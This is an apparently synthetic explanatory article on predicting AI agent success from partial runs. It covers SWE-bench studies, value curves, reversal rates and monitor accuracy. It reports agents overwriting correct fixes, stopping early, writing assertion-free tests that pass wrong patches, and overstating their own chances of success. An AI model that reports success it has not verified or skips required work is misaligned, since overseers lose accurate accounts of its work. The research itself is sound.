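# How well mid-run progress signals predict whether an AI agent will complete its task

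## Runs, partial runs and what it means to predict success

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program, usually called a scaffold, that lets the model read files, run commands, look at the results and act again. Agents work on tasks that take dozens or hundreds of these actions, and in most cases nobody learns whether the agent succeeded until it has stopped and an automatic test has checked the result. People who build and evaluate agents would like to know sooner, so they use signals from the unfinished run, such as the number of tests passing so far or a trained model's guess about the outcome, as evidence of how the run will end. Researchers are still studying how far to trust these signals, and much of their work dates from 2026.

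### One task, one run

Much of that research uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) made of 500 bug fixes from twelve open-source Python projects. One of its tasks, matplotlib-25960, concerns Matplotlib, a charting library that can split a figure into panels and accepts two numbers for the space between them. dswelch (2023) reported in *Added logic to apply wspace and hspace in subfigures without constrained layout* that the two numbers had no effect unless the user switched on a special layout mode. dswelch's repair did not work for more than two rows or columns of panels. Another contributor then wrote *FIX: wspace and hspace in subfigures without layout engine*, which changes only the method that creates the panels.

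An agent attempting this task gets the bug report and the code as it stood before the repair, but not the human repair or the tests. It has to edit the code so that it passes two sets of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one set that fails on the broken code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and another that already passed and should keep passing. The attempt counts as a failure unless both sets pass. The tests can be small. For one bug in the algebra library SymPy, the deciding test only checks that a function returns the correct result for one expression that used to crash it. The benchmark's annotators estimated that 39% of the tasks would take a human under fifteen minutes and another 52% under an hour (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*).

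OpenAI explains in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that scores on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training. The benchmark is still useful for research on prediction because so many recorded runs with known outcomes exist. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) gathered 7,805 of them in *EarlyEval*.

A run is one attempt at one task. Each step in a run consists of some reasoning by the model, one action, and whatever the action returned. On a repair task, the agent typically reads code, edits it, runs its own checks and submits. The run ends when the agent submits or uses up its step budget. Since the agent cannot see the hidden tests, it cannot be sure that it has finished. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step and later ran the hidden tests on each saved version. In the successful runs of Qwen3-Coder,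 a model with downloadable weights, the first correct repair appeared at a median of step 30, and the median run stopped at step 48.

Success also depends partly on chance. The model samples its output at random, so the same agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in another. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran one agent eight times on each of 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks. It solved 77 tasks every time, never solved 28, and solved the other 45 in some runs but not others.

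### What a full run costs

Shi and colleagues took the following figures from the OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard, in June 2026. They show the cost of one pass (one run at every task in the benchmark) for the cheapest and the most expensive of three models: Claude 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Dearest pass | Cheapest pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 | $2,270 (Claude 5) | $641 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
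| GAIA | 165 | $1,305 (Claude 5) | $122 (GPT-5.5) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | $935 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | $715 (Claude 5) |
| SWT-bench | 500 | $810 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | $460 (GPT-5.5) |
| Commit0 | 54 | $674 (Claude 5) | $64 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

That is under two dollars for a SWE-bench Verified task and up to about twelve dollars for a Commit0 task. Most laboratories can afford a single pass, but a team tuning an agent pays for another after every change to the prompt, scaffold or model, and a development cycle can include dozens of passes.

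Long runs cost more than their length suggests, because at every step the scaffold sends the model the whole history so far. If each step adds about c tokens (word fragments, the unit in which providers bill), a run of T steps makes the model read c(1 + 2 + … + T), or about cT²/2, tokens, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the reading. Providers steeply discount text the model has already processed. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test of agents that search an archive of scanned financial records, lists prices for Claude Opus 5.5 of $4 per million fresh input tokens and $0.20 per million re-read ones. Even so, the average attempt re-read 2.31 million tokens to write 16,100, and the re-reading made up roughly 30% of its $1.56 bill. The complete test cost $130 with GPT-6.1 Sol, $328 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $514 with Gemini 4 Argon. Stopping early looks attractive because the late steps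 of a run cost the most.

### The value of a partial run

Everything that has happened in a run up to step t makes up its history, h_t: the task text, every action and every result. Shen and colleagues define the value of that partial run as

V(h_t) = Pr[success | h_t, this agent, B − t steps left]

where B is the budget the run began with. Before the first step, V is simply the agent's pass rate on the task. At the end it is 1 or 0. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, work with the same quantity and give it a concrete reading: go back to that exact point, let the agent continue many times over, and count how often it succeeds. Shen and colleagues did this for 107 failed runs of two agents, at considerable expense.

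V depends on the agent and the budget as much as on the state of the code. If a stronger model takes over the half-finished repair, V changes. If the remaining budget is cut from fifty steps to five, V may fall sharply even though the code is the same. The agent's own estimate of its chances is separate from V and may be wrong.

V can rise or fall during a run, but its expected value one step later, averaged over everything that might happen next, equals its value now. If a fall were foreseeable, V would already be lower. A quantity that climbs and never falls, such as the number of files the agent has read or edited so far, therefore cannot be a probability of success. It measures progress, meaning how much of the work is done, which can be a very poor guide to whether the agent will succeed.

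Shen and colleagues examined a 57-step run on the Matplotlib bug. After step 5, when the agent had just read the code for the panels, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded. At step 6 it ran a harmless file search and turned to GridSpec, a different part of the library, on the theory that the spacing had to be handled there. From that point, 0 of 32 continuations succeeded. The theory was plausible (the people discussing dswelch's repair had considered GridSpec too), but this agent practically never recovered from it. It made its first edit at step 23, and the first visible sign of trouble came at step 31. Any count of work done would have kept rising for about fifty steps after success had become very unlikely.

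The opposite case, in which a run has made no progress but is likely to succeed, is more common. On each of the 77 tasks that the agent solved eight times out of eight, a new run at step 0 has no progress and is very likely to succeed. Eight successes don't prove that the agent will always succeed, since a task with a true pass rate of 70% would produce the same result about one time in seventeen.

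Agents seem to make different errors when judging their current progress and when forecasting their final result. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) asked eight models acting as embodied agents, which carry out physical tasks, how much of the task they had completed and how much they would have completed by the end. Their forecasts started near complete success and fell towards the true result. Their judgements of current progress became more biased as the work went on, probably because a half-done task is harder to check than an untouched one.

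### Signals that stand in for the value

Nobody can afford to resume every run dozens of times, so in practice evaluators use something cheaper.

- A partial score counts the finished parts of the task, such as subgoals reached or tests that pass so far.
- A process reward model is a second model, trained to grade the individual steps of a run instead of its final result.
- A learned value estimate comes from a model that has trained on the outcomes of many runs and tries to output V directly.
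- Monitors watch for signs of coming failure, which may be repeated edits, error messages or patterns in the model's internal activity.
- The agent's own forecast is what it answers when someone asks how likely it is to succeed.

### How to read a predictor's accuracy

In a hypothetical example, a monitor labels each of 100 runs "on track" or "failing" at its halfway point. The runs then continue until they finish.

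| Label at halfway | Run succeeds | Run fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On track | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Failing | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The monitor flagged 5 of the 50 successful runs as failing, so its false-positive rate is 10%. An evaluator who stopped every flagged run would have killed these 5 by mistake. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which is 35 of 40, or 87.5%. People often confuse the two measures because both concern false alarms, but the false-positive rate is a share of the successful runs, while precision is a share of the flags. A reversal is a run that is labelled "on track" but fails. This happened in 15 of the 60 runs with that label, a reversal rate of 25%.

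AUROC is the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen successful run higher than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half. In the table, the success is labelled "on track" and the failure "failing" in 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of such pairs, and both runs get the same label in 34%. The AUROC is therefore 0.63 + 0.17 = 0.80, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Most real predictors output a number instead of a label, and AUROC then measures how well that number ranks runs, without requiring a cut-off. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) reports that published values for failure predictors are often between 0.85 and 0.94. However, these figures pool runs of many tasks, so a predictor can score well just by telling hard tasks from easy ones.

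AUROC measures only how well a predictor ranks runs. Raghu and colleagues point out that any rescaling that preserves the order of the probabilities leaves AUROC unchanged, so halving them all has no effect on it. Calibration measures whether the probabilities match how often runs succeed, so about 75% of the runs given a 75% chance should succeed. The invented monitor would be calibrated if "on track" stood for 75% and "failing" for 12.5%. Giving every run in the table a 50% chance would also be perfectly calibrated, but it would be useless for telling which runs are more likely to succeed.

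A model's average estimate can become more accurate while its ranking of runs gets worse. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the chance of success a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through runs on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% of the tasks. Its average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending much closer to the true rate, while its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. These AUROC figures are rough with only 100 tasks, but the pattern makes sense because the model's estimates fell for successes and failures alike. That corrected much of the error in the average without improving the ranking.

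### The same signal at two success rates

The invented table has equal numbers of successes and failures. Real agents rarely oblige. Keep the monitor exactly as it is, so that it labels 90% of eventual successes and 30% of eventual failures "on track", and let p be the agent's overall success rate. Bayes' rule gives the reversal rate:

Pr[fails | on track] = 0.3(1 − p) / (0.3(1 − p) + 0.9p)

For an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, 57% of the runs that look on track will fail (0.24 / 0.42). For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, about 8% will (0.06 / 0.78). Precision is higher for the weak agent, with 97% of flagged runs failing, compared with 64% for the strong one. The AUROC is 0.80 and the false-positive rate 10% in both cases. Calibration does not carry over from one agent to the other, because "on track" means a 43% chance of success for the weak agent and 92% for the strong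 one.

Both rates are realistic, and the pass rate on a benchmark can rise from one to the other quickly. OpenAI reports that frontier models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A reversal rate measured at the start of that period would have been badly out of date by the end. The calculation also assumes that the 90% and the 30% stay the same as agents improve, which is doubtful because Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that run-level signals were more pronounced in weaker agents.

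### Stopping, scoring, spending

How accurate a prediction has to be depends on its use. Stopping a run is the most demanding use, because every false alarm ends a run that would have succeeded. If the invented monitor were applied to 100 runs of the agent that succeeds 80% of the time, it would stop 22 of them, including 8 that would have succeeded. A predictor used this way needs a low false-positive rate and has to tell a bad run from a good run of the same task.

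An evaluator may instead record the prediction as the run's score, as Shi and colleagues do for runs they halt. The accuracy of an agent's total score then depends less on how many predictions are wrong than on whether the errors cancel out. Scoring all 100 of the strong agent's runs by their halfway labels gives it 78 successes instead of 80, although 14 of the labels are wrong. The weak agent gets 42 instead of 20, because nearly all its wrong labels are failed runs that were predicted to succeed.

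Deciding which tasks to allocate more compute to requires an easier kind of prediction. Whether to give a task five more attempts, or a stronger model, depends mostly on how hard the task is for this agent, so a predictor that cannot distinguish between two runs of the same task may still be useful. It may not need to see a run, since the bug report alone gives a good indication of how hard the bug will be to fix.

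## How often visible progress is lost before the end

A run that looks good halfway can still fail. The agent may solve the task and then break its own solution, or it may make partial progress and never finish. Breaking a correct solution is rare. In the largest count so far, 1–8% of coding runs that reached a correct patch (the agent's changes to the code) went on to fail. Failing to finish after partial progress is far more common, and on some benchmarks it accounts for most of the failures of capable agents.

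### Solved, then broken

The 1–8% comes from the step-by-step recordings of Cim and colleagues, who ran the hidden tests on the saved patches only after each run had ended, so the measurement could not affect what the agent did. If F is the earliest step whose patch passes and S is the step at which the agent stops, then

time to first correct patch = F

termination lag = S − F

normalised termination lag = (S − F) / S

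The experiments cover five models, three benchmarks and two scaffolds. The benchmarks are SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages. The scaffolds are OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. For four of the models, all running in OpenHands, the researchers also traced what happened to each correct patch.

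| Model and benchmark | First correct patch (median step) | Termination lag (median steps) | Lag as share of run | Patch stays correct | Breaks, then repaired | Breaks, run fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 30 | 16 | 35% | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 34 | 18 | 37% | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 38 | 57 | 60% | 84% | 11% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 51 | 56 | 54% | 61% | 31% | 8% |
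| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 9 | 6 | 36% | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Seed-OSS, Pro | 26 | – | – | 79% | 17% | 4% |

The two lag columns cover runs that ended solved, and the other columns cover every run that reached a correct patch. The researchers did not trace Claude Haiku 5.5's patches in this way, but it had its first correct patch at a median of step 9 and then worked for another 10 steps. Each agent attempted each task only once, and Seed-OSS solved few tasks, so its row is based on a small sample.

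Agents broke many correct patches that the last column doesn't show, because they later repaired them. Laguna-XS.2 broke a correct patch in 39% of the Multilingual runs that had one, but repaired it about four times out of five. Qwen3-Coder broke one in 18% of such runs and repaired little more than half of them. A check made between the break and the repair would find a failing patch in a run that is going to succeed.

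Part of the difference between the two models may just be that Laguna-XS.2 had more steps in which to break a correct patch. On Verified, it continued for 57 steps after its first correct patch and broke it in 16% of runs, while Qwen3-Coder continued for 16 steps and broke it in 4%. Dividing the percentage of runs by the number of extra steps is crude, but it gives a little over a quarter of a percentage point per step for both models.

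These losses are also a small share of failures. Qwen3-Coder solved 219 of the 500 Verified tasks, so its 1% loss is about two of its 281 failures. Laguna-XS.2 solved 144 of the 300 Multilingual tasks, so its 8% loss is about a dozen of its 156 failures. Stopping every run at exactly the right moment would have raised Qwen3-Coder's score by about 0.4 percentage points and Laguna-XS.2's by about 4.

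In the same recordings, Qwen3-Coder's first edit to the source code was already correct in 82% of the Verified runs in which it ever reached a correct patch. In those runs, the code stays unchanged for about thirty steps and then becomes correct in a single step. A partial score based only on the state of the code therefore can't show any progress for most of the time when a prediction would be useful. Harder tasks give such a score more to measure. On Pro, Seed-OSS got its first edit right in 38% of the runs that reached a correct patch, and it needed 3.6 distinct patches on average.

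### A correct repair that disappeared

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, follow one loss of progress step by step. The task, django-15277, is to fix a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. Django's class for text fields attached a maximum-length check even to fields with no maximum length. The human fix puts the line that attaches the check inside a condition.

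Qwen3-32B, working in a scaffold called SWE-agent, wrote exactly this repair at step 34. Fourteen steps later it tried to make the same repair again, this time by replacing a larger block of text. The replacement left out a neighbouring line that stores the rules the database should use for sorting and comparing text, so the field no longer initialised properly. The final patch contained none of the agent's changes to Django itself, only a script for reproducing the original error. When the researchers ran the official tests on the patch from step 34, it passed them all.

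In 97 of 914 failed SWE-agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, all of which had edited the right functions, the agent had at some point written more than half of what the human fix adds and removed more than half of what that fix deletes. It then spoiled or overwrote the edit, typically six steps later. Five of the 97 lost edits matched the human fix exactly, and all five passed the official tests. Another 25 nearly matched it, 66 matched it in part, and one turned out to be something else.

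Since the 914 runs were drawn from 1,607 failures, the 97 make up 6% of failures and the five exact matches 0.3%. The 0.3% is a minimum, because a correct repair can look different from the human one. The 6% probably overestimates the share of failures in which a correct solution was destroyed, since a patch that shares half its text with a correct one can easily be wrong. Cim and colleagues tested whether each patch worked instead of comparing its text, and found losses on Verified in the same low range.

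Kim and colleagues also checked whether long runs lose good edits more often. They divided the 914 failed runs into quarters by length and found that in each quarter, the agent had spoiled a near-correct edit in 10–11% of runs. This seems to conflict with the idea that an agent is more likely to lose a good edit the longer it runs. But the comparison includes only failures, so it leaves out every run in which the agent broke its patch and then repaired it, and most breakages in the Laguna-XS.2 runs were repaired.

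### The right functions, the wrong patch

Most failed runs never contain a correct patch, but many find the code that needs changing. Kim and colleagues compared 16,758 runs, by seven models in three scaffolds, with the human repairs. For each failed run, they recorded whether the agent had opened the right files, read the right functions and edited those functions. An agent met each criterion if it covered at least half of the files or functions changed in the human repair. For the five more capable models, including GPT-5, 60–69% of failed runs on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent and OpenHands edited the right functions but still produced a wrong patch.

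This is a share of failed runs, but a monitor has to estimate how often a run fails once it has edited the right functions. The published numbers allow a rough estimate. GPT-5 in SWE-agent solved 330 of 500 tasks, and about 111 of its failed runs had edited the right functions. If every successful run also edited them, 111 of 441 runs that edited the right functions failed, or 25%. For Qwen3-235B, which solved 225 tasks, the same calculation gives 42%. Both rates would be higher if some successful runs changed other functions. Finding the right functions clearly matters, since different models that solve the same task nearly always change the same ones, but it is weak evidence of the quality of the change. The average human repair on these benchmarks touches only about two functions, so an agent can find them all and still have the hardest part of the task to do.

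The 60–69% figure also comes from a single benchmark. On PolyBench Verified, a set of 382 tasks in four programming languages, the figure for the same five models in SWE-agent was 21–33%, because the agents more often failed to open the right files or read the right functions.

In 266 of the 914 failed runs, the largest single group, the agent edited the right file at least three times and kept none of those edits. GPT-5 did this on a Django task about interpreting two-digit years. It rewrote the right piece of code twice without getting it right. Two more edits failed because the text they were meant to replace was no longer there, and the agent then submitted a change to an unrelated file. Such thrashing made up 10.5% of the shortest quarter of failures and 52.9% of the longest quarter. A long run with repeated edits to one file is therefore a worse sign than length alone, although the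 thrashing may well have made the runs longer.

Another way to measure how close a failed run came to succeeding is to compare it with successful runs. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) collected OpenHands runs by eight models and kept the 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks with at least five successful runs. They merged successful runs of each task into a map of known ways to solve it, then scored every run by how much of the map it covered and how sensibly it moved between exploring, editing and checking. Of 679 failed runs, 54.9% scored at least 40 out of 100 and were labelled "Partial-fail".

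The Partial-fail label means that a failed run resembled successful ones. Nobody checked how much of the repair was finished or resumed the runs to see whether they could be saved, so the suggestion by Sahoo and colleagues that about half of failures are recoverable is a guess. The sample also favours a high estimate because it leaves out tasks that agents hardly ever solve. The scoring rule shows how little resemblance guarantees. A successful run gets ten points for succeeding and counts as a "Lucky Pass" if its total is still below 47. Without those ten points, every one of the roughly 370 Partial-fail runs scored higher than any of the 122 Lucky Passes.

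### Partial credit outside bug fixing

Evaluators in other fields usually measure progress with subgoals. If a task has K subgoals and z_k is 1 when the agent has completed the k-th and 0 otherwise, the progress rate is

(z_1 + z_2 + … + z_K) / K

Reporting progress alongside success goes back at least to AgentBoard, a 2024 benchmark by Ma and colleagues. Progress scores differ in whether they can fall during a run. A score that records the highest share of subgoals completed so far does not drop when the agent undoes one, so it cannot show that a solution was lost.

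*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes two checks on a subgoal-completion score for web agents. Completing every subgoal should coincide with success, and runs that complete more subgoals should succeed more often. *JHiMA-WebRL* (2026) applied the second check to web tasks and found that success rose steadily with the share of subgoals completed. The correlation was moderate, with a Kendall's tau of 0.516 (0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement in rank). The result covers subgoals completed over whole runs, so it does not show how well a count taken halfway would predict success.

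Agents can earn much of the available credit while completing few tasks. On *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on a desktop computer, the strong agents all earned between 41% and 54% of the available credit but completed only 8–20% of the tasks. Because a completed task earns full credit, the unfinished ones must have earned roughly 26–50% on average. Using more inference mostly raised partial credit.

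Much of this gap between progress rate and success rate arises because an agent must complete every subgoal to succeed. Suppose a task has ten subgoals and the agent completes each with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Its average progress rate is 80%, but it completes the whole task only 11% of the time (0.8^10). Once it has completed the first five subgoals, its chance of success rises to 33% (0.8^5), so it is still twice as likely to fail as to succeed. Real subgoals are not independent, and an early error can ruin everything after it or be harmless, but the example shows how a high progress rate can accompany a low success rate.

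Visible progress is less likely to lead to completion on longer tasks. *SkillHorizon* (2026), which builds tasks of increasing length out of smaller skills, found that the mean share of local goals completed fell from 90.4% at the smallest workload to 46.8% at the largest. In six of its environments, agents completed more goals as the tasks grew, but the number required grew faster. A raw count of completed goals would therefore have risen while the chance of finishing the task fell. Runs on *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of long command-line tasks, took 89 minutes and cost $10.80 on average. Agents often ran out of time after completing part of the work, so some of those failures depend on the time limit.

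Other agents stop too soon. *OS-Marathon* (2026) tests agents on computer work that repeats the same steps for many documents. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to fill in an insurance form from five supporting files, but it emailed the form after entering only two. A monitor could not have predicted from those two entries that the agent would leave out the other three files. GPT-5.4 finished 16.2% of the benchmark's easier tasks and 6.8% of its harder ones.

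The clearest counts come from *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026), which used ten websites built for the purpose and 1,800 tasks, such as finding a certain colleague's message and reacting to it with a certain emoji. The websites record exactly what the agent has seen and done, which shows whether it found the right item before committing to an action. One agent found the right message but reacted with the wrong emoji. The last column of the table below is calculated from the published rates.

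| Agent | Finds the right item | Fails after finding it | Share of its failures that come after finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 49.2% | 26.1% | 20% |
| Fara-7B | 47.3% | 25.0% | 18% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 43.3% | 21.4% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 66.3% | 13.3% | 21% |
| OpenAI CUA (GPT-5.4) | 89.4% | 7.6% | 39% |
| Claude CUA (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 91.0% | 6.3% | 39% |

The two right-hand columns move in opposite directions. A strong agent that finds the item nearly always finishes the task, so finding it predicts success much better for Claude than for UI-TARS. But strong agents seldom fail to find the item, so a larger share of their failures happens after they find it. Late failures are becoming rarer, but someone who reads only failed runs would conclude that they are a growing problem.

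Partial credit can mislead even when it is based on the same tests that decide success. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, gave a Qwen3-Coder agent eight attempts at each of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a difficult coding benchmark. The agent solved none of them, but on 17 tasks its best attempt passed at least one of the tests that a repair must turn from failing to passing. On four of those tasks it passed more than half of these tests, including 78 of 115 on one task.

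### Why the 1–8% does not apply to what a monitor can see

The 1–8% figure means that once a coding agent's patch passes the hidden tests, 92–99% of runs still pass at the end. But a monitor cannot run the hidden tests, and it does not have the human repair or the location of the right item on a website. It has only the information available to the agent, which in coding is mostly the output of tests the agent chose or wrote.

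Those tests accept many wrong patches. Mohsin and colleagues had their untrained agent write tests for a fixed collection of patches whose correctness they knew. The tests accepted 68% of the correct patches and 30% of the wrong ones. Only 23.5% of the accepted patches were correct, largely because few patches in the collection were correct (roughly one in eight, as the three figures imply). With equal numbers of correct and wrong patches, about 69% of the accepted patches would have been correct. The agent's median test contained no assertions, the statements that compare a result with the expected one, so it could hardly fail unless something crashed. A test that an agent writes for its own patch may also repeat the agent's misreading of the bug report.

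In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed about 6,000 runs of eight open models and compared the results of the agents' own tests with those of the hidden tests. For 414 runs in which the agent's tests passed at some point, they report the state of the patch at the first pass and at the end.

| Patch when the agent's own tests first pass | Correct at the end | Wrong at the end | Total |
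|---|---|---|---|
| Correct by the hidden tests | 278 | 11 | 289 |
| Wrong by the hidden tests | 3 | 122 | 125 |
| Total | 281 | 133 | 414 |

Of the 289 runs with a truly correct patch, 11 lost it, a rate of 3.8%, which is well inside the range that Cim and colleagues report. A monitor, however, cannot distinguish these runs from those in which a wrong patch passes the tests. Across both groups, 133 of the 414 runs with passing tests end in failure, a reversal rate of 32%. In more than nine in ten of those reversals, the patch was wrong from the start.

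Even the 11 may be too many, because these counts use an early scoring method that overlooked edits the agent had already staged in Git, the program that tracks code changes. Some final patches therefore looked empty, and runs that had kept their solution appeared to have lost it. Initially, on 78 tasks from seven other code libraries, submitting the last patch that had passed the agent's tests seemed to raise the share solved by 3.2 percentage points, but the gain was zero after the error was corrected. Cim and colleagues compared the full state of the code with the original version at every step, which should avoid this mistake.

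Choosing better tests helps only somewhat. Yang and colleagues looked at which tests had passed in 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B. In about half of the runs, the agent had run the test file that the hidden tests belong to, and 28% of those patches were still wrong. When it had run other tests from the same code library, 40% were wrong.

The scaffold also affects what happens after the tests pass. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-27B turned a wrong patch into a correct one after a pass in only 2–6% of the runs with a passing test. In SWE-agent, the same model ran its tests more often and kept editing for longer, and its later changes fixed 24 wrong patches and broke only three correct ones. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they fixed. A reversal rate measured on one agent may therefore be wrong for the same model in another scaffold, even if the signal is identical.

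Some agents rarely produce the signal. In 230 runs on 115 Django and SymPy tasks, Qwen3-Coder issued only 34 commands that Yang and colleagues could recognise as running the library's tests. It checked its repairs with its own short scripts instead, and a script that finished without an error was weaker evidence than a passing test.

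## Measuring a run's prospects by resuming it many times

A monitor has to estimate a partial run's chance of success from the information available to it. Shen and colleagues measured that chance directly by resuming failed runs of coding agents many times from chosen steps. The result is a value curve, which shows how the chance of success changes from the first step of a run to the last. About half of the runs they traced with their main agent had almost no chance of success left before the agent had changed any code.

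### Rebuilding the middle of a run

The main agent was Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, with a budget of 100 steps. It succeeded in 68% of its original runs. To rebuild a run at step t, the researchers started a fresh copy of the task's software environment and reran the recorded commands in order. After each command, they compared the output, exit code and changed files with the record. They ignored harmless differences, such as timestamps and memory addresses, under 26 rules fixed in advance. Any other mismatch disqualified the run, because the agent would have been continuing from a state it had never been in. This ruled out 24 of 94 runs, mostly because a command had printed something random, such as a token or a list in no fixed order.

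If the replay works, the researchers save the environment at the start, every five steps up to step 50, every ten steps after that, and just before the final step. For each continuation, they give the agent the recorded history up to step t with nothing added, the remaining 100 − t steps, and a new random seed. They then run the benchmark's hidden tests to check whether the finished patch is correct.

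If s of n continuations succeed, the estimated value is s/n, with a standard error of √(V(1 − V)/n). When V is 0.5, that is 0.18 for eight continuations and 0.09 for 32. Precision is expensive, so the researchers spend most where the value seems to change:

1. They run eight continuations from every saved point.
2. Where neighbouring estimates differ by at least 0.25, they test the midpoint and keep halving the interval until the drop lies between two consecutive steps. They do this for up to three intervals.
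3. They raise the count to 32 on both sides of the largest drop.
4. They look for the earliest step at which the value is almost certainly below 15%. If all 24 continuations from a step fail, it qualifies, because the upper 95% confidence limit is then 10%. One success in 24 is enough to disqualify it.

The step found in the last stage is the point of no return. A complete curve took 331 continuations on average.

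### How the losses add up

The drop at step t, and its share of the whole loss, are

Δ_t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t)

ρ_t = Δ_t / V(h_0)

When all the drops are added together, every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_T = V(h_0) − V(h_T)

A failed run ends with V(h_T) = 0. Its drops therefore add up to V(h_0), the agent's pass rate on the task, and the shares add up to 1. A step that improves the agent's chances has a negative share.

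In one 65-step run on a Django bug, django-16938, the value fell as follows.

| After step | Value | Drop since the row above | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | – | – |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 32% |
| 10 | 0.22 (7 of 32) | 0.16 | 29% |
| 11 | 0.03 (1 of 32) | 0.19 | 33% |
| 65 | 0 | 0.03 | 6% |

At step 11, the agent ran its own test script, which crashed. That step was also the point of no return, eight steps before the agent's first edit and 54 steps before it submitted its patch.

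Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if one step accounts for at least half of the loss, and an erosion otherwise. The Django run is an erosion because its largest single drop is only a third of the total, even though the whole loss happened within eleven steps. To calculate these shares, the researchers first fit a curve that never rises, because random variation in small samples would otherwise look like extra drops.

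*Before the Fall* makes a similar comparison on 120 tool-use tasks, such as managing calendars and refunds. It compares the probability of failure from a partial run with the probability from the start, which separates tasks the agent was likely to fail anyway from runs that went wrong partway through.

### Sudden and gradual failure

The curves cover only tasks that the agent solved in two to six of its eight original runs, because a run has little chance of success to lose on a task the agent nearly always fails, and failures are rare accidents on a task it nearly always solves. This left 21 of the 150 tasks for Qwen3.6-27B, and the researchers traced 47 failed runs on them. They then repeated the study with a weaker model, Qwen3.5-9B.

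| | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in the original runs | 68% | 34% |
| Tasks solved 2–6 times out of 8 | 21 | 44 |
| Failed runs traced | 47 | 60 |
| Sudden failures (cliffs) | 17 | 20 |
| Gradual failures (erosions) | 30 | 40 |
| Median position of the largest drop | 28% of the run | 27% of the run |
| Median steps from there to the point of no return | 6 | 19 |
| Runs lost only at the last step | 0 | 9 |
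| Curves with a clear recovery | 2 | 5 |

Roughly two-thirds of failures are gradual for both agents. The largest drop usually comes early. With Qwen3.6-27B, it came at or before the first edit in 35 of 47 runs. The median point of no return was step 31, in runs with a median length of 75 steps. By a count from the published step numbers, 23 runs had passed the point of no return before the first edit. A score computed from the code could not have given any warning by that point in those runs, because the code had not changed yet.

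The step with the largest drop in value rarely looks important. In 81% of cases the agent was only reading something at that step, compared with 75% of all steps. In the Matplotlib run described earlier, the agent was running a harmless file search when it adopted a wrong theory. A SymPy run lost value more slowly. Six of eight continuations from step 5 succeeded, but the agent then pursued a mistaken idea about which function was producing invalid numbers, and by step 28 the run had almost no chance of success.

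By contrast, the nine Qwen3.5-9B runs lost at the last step all ended when the agent submitted its patch. According to the published shares, their value one step earlier was between about 0.4 and 0.9. Even a monitor with access to the exact value would have rated most of them likely to succeed just before they failed.

Recoveries are probably more common than the table shows. Shen and colleagues count one only when the value rises from one measurement to the next by more than chance could easily explain, and with eight continuations per point, only a very large rise qualifies. One run on Sphinx, a documentation tool, passed its point of no return at step 76, yet four of eight continuations succeeded from step 94 and all eight from step 96. The original run then used up its 100 steps and failed, and it is not one of the two recoveries counted. The sample also leaves out every run that recovered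 and went on to succeed.

The name "point of no return" is too strong, because it marks a step where the chance of success is very likely below 15%, and some runs with a 10% chance do succeed. In four of the 47 curves, the largest drop comes after this point. Two of those four have their point of no return at step 0, which means the task was harder for the agent than it had appeared from its eight original runs.

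Part of the decline comes from the step limit, since a continuation from step 80 has only 20 steps left. The researchers remeasured ten runs of each agent, giving every continuation the full 100 steps. The largest drop moved later in four of the ten Qwen3.6-27B runs and in all ten Qwen3.5-9B runs. For Qwen3.5-9B, the weaker agent, 58% of continuations ran out of steps, above the 35% limit the researchers had set for a valid measurement, so its curves reflect both mistakes and a lack of time.

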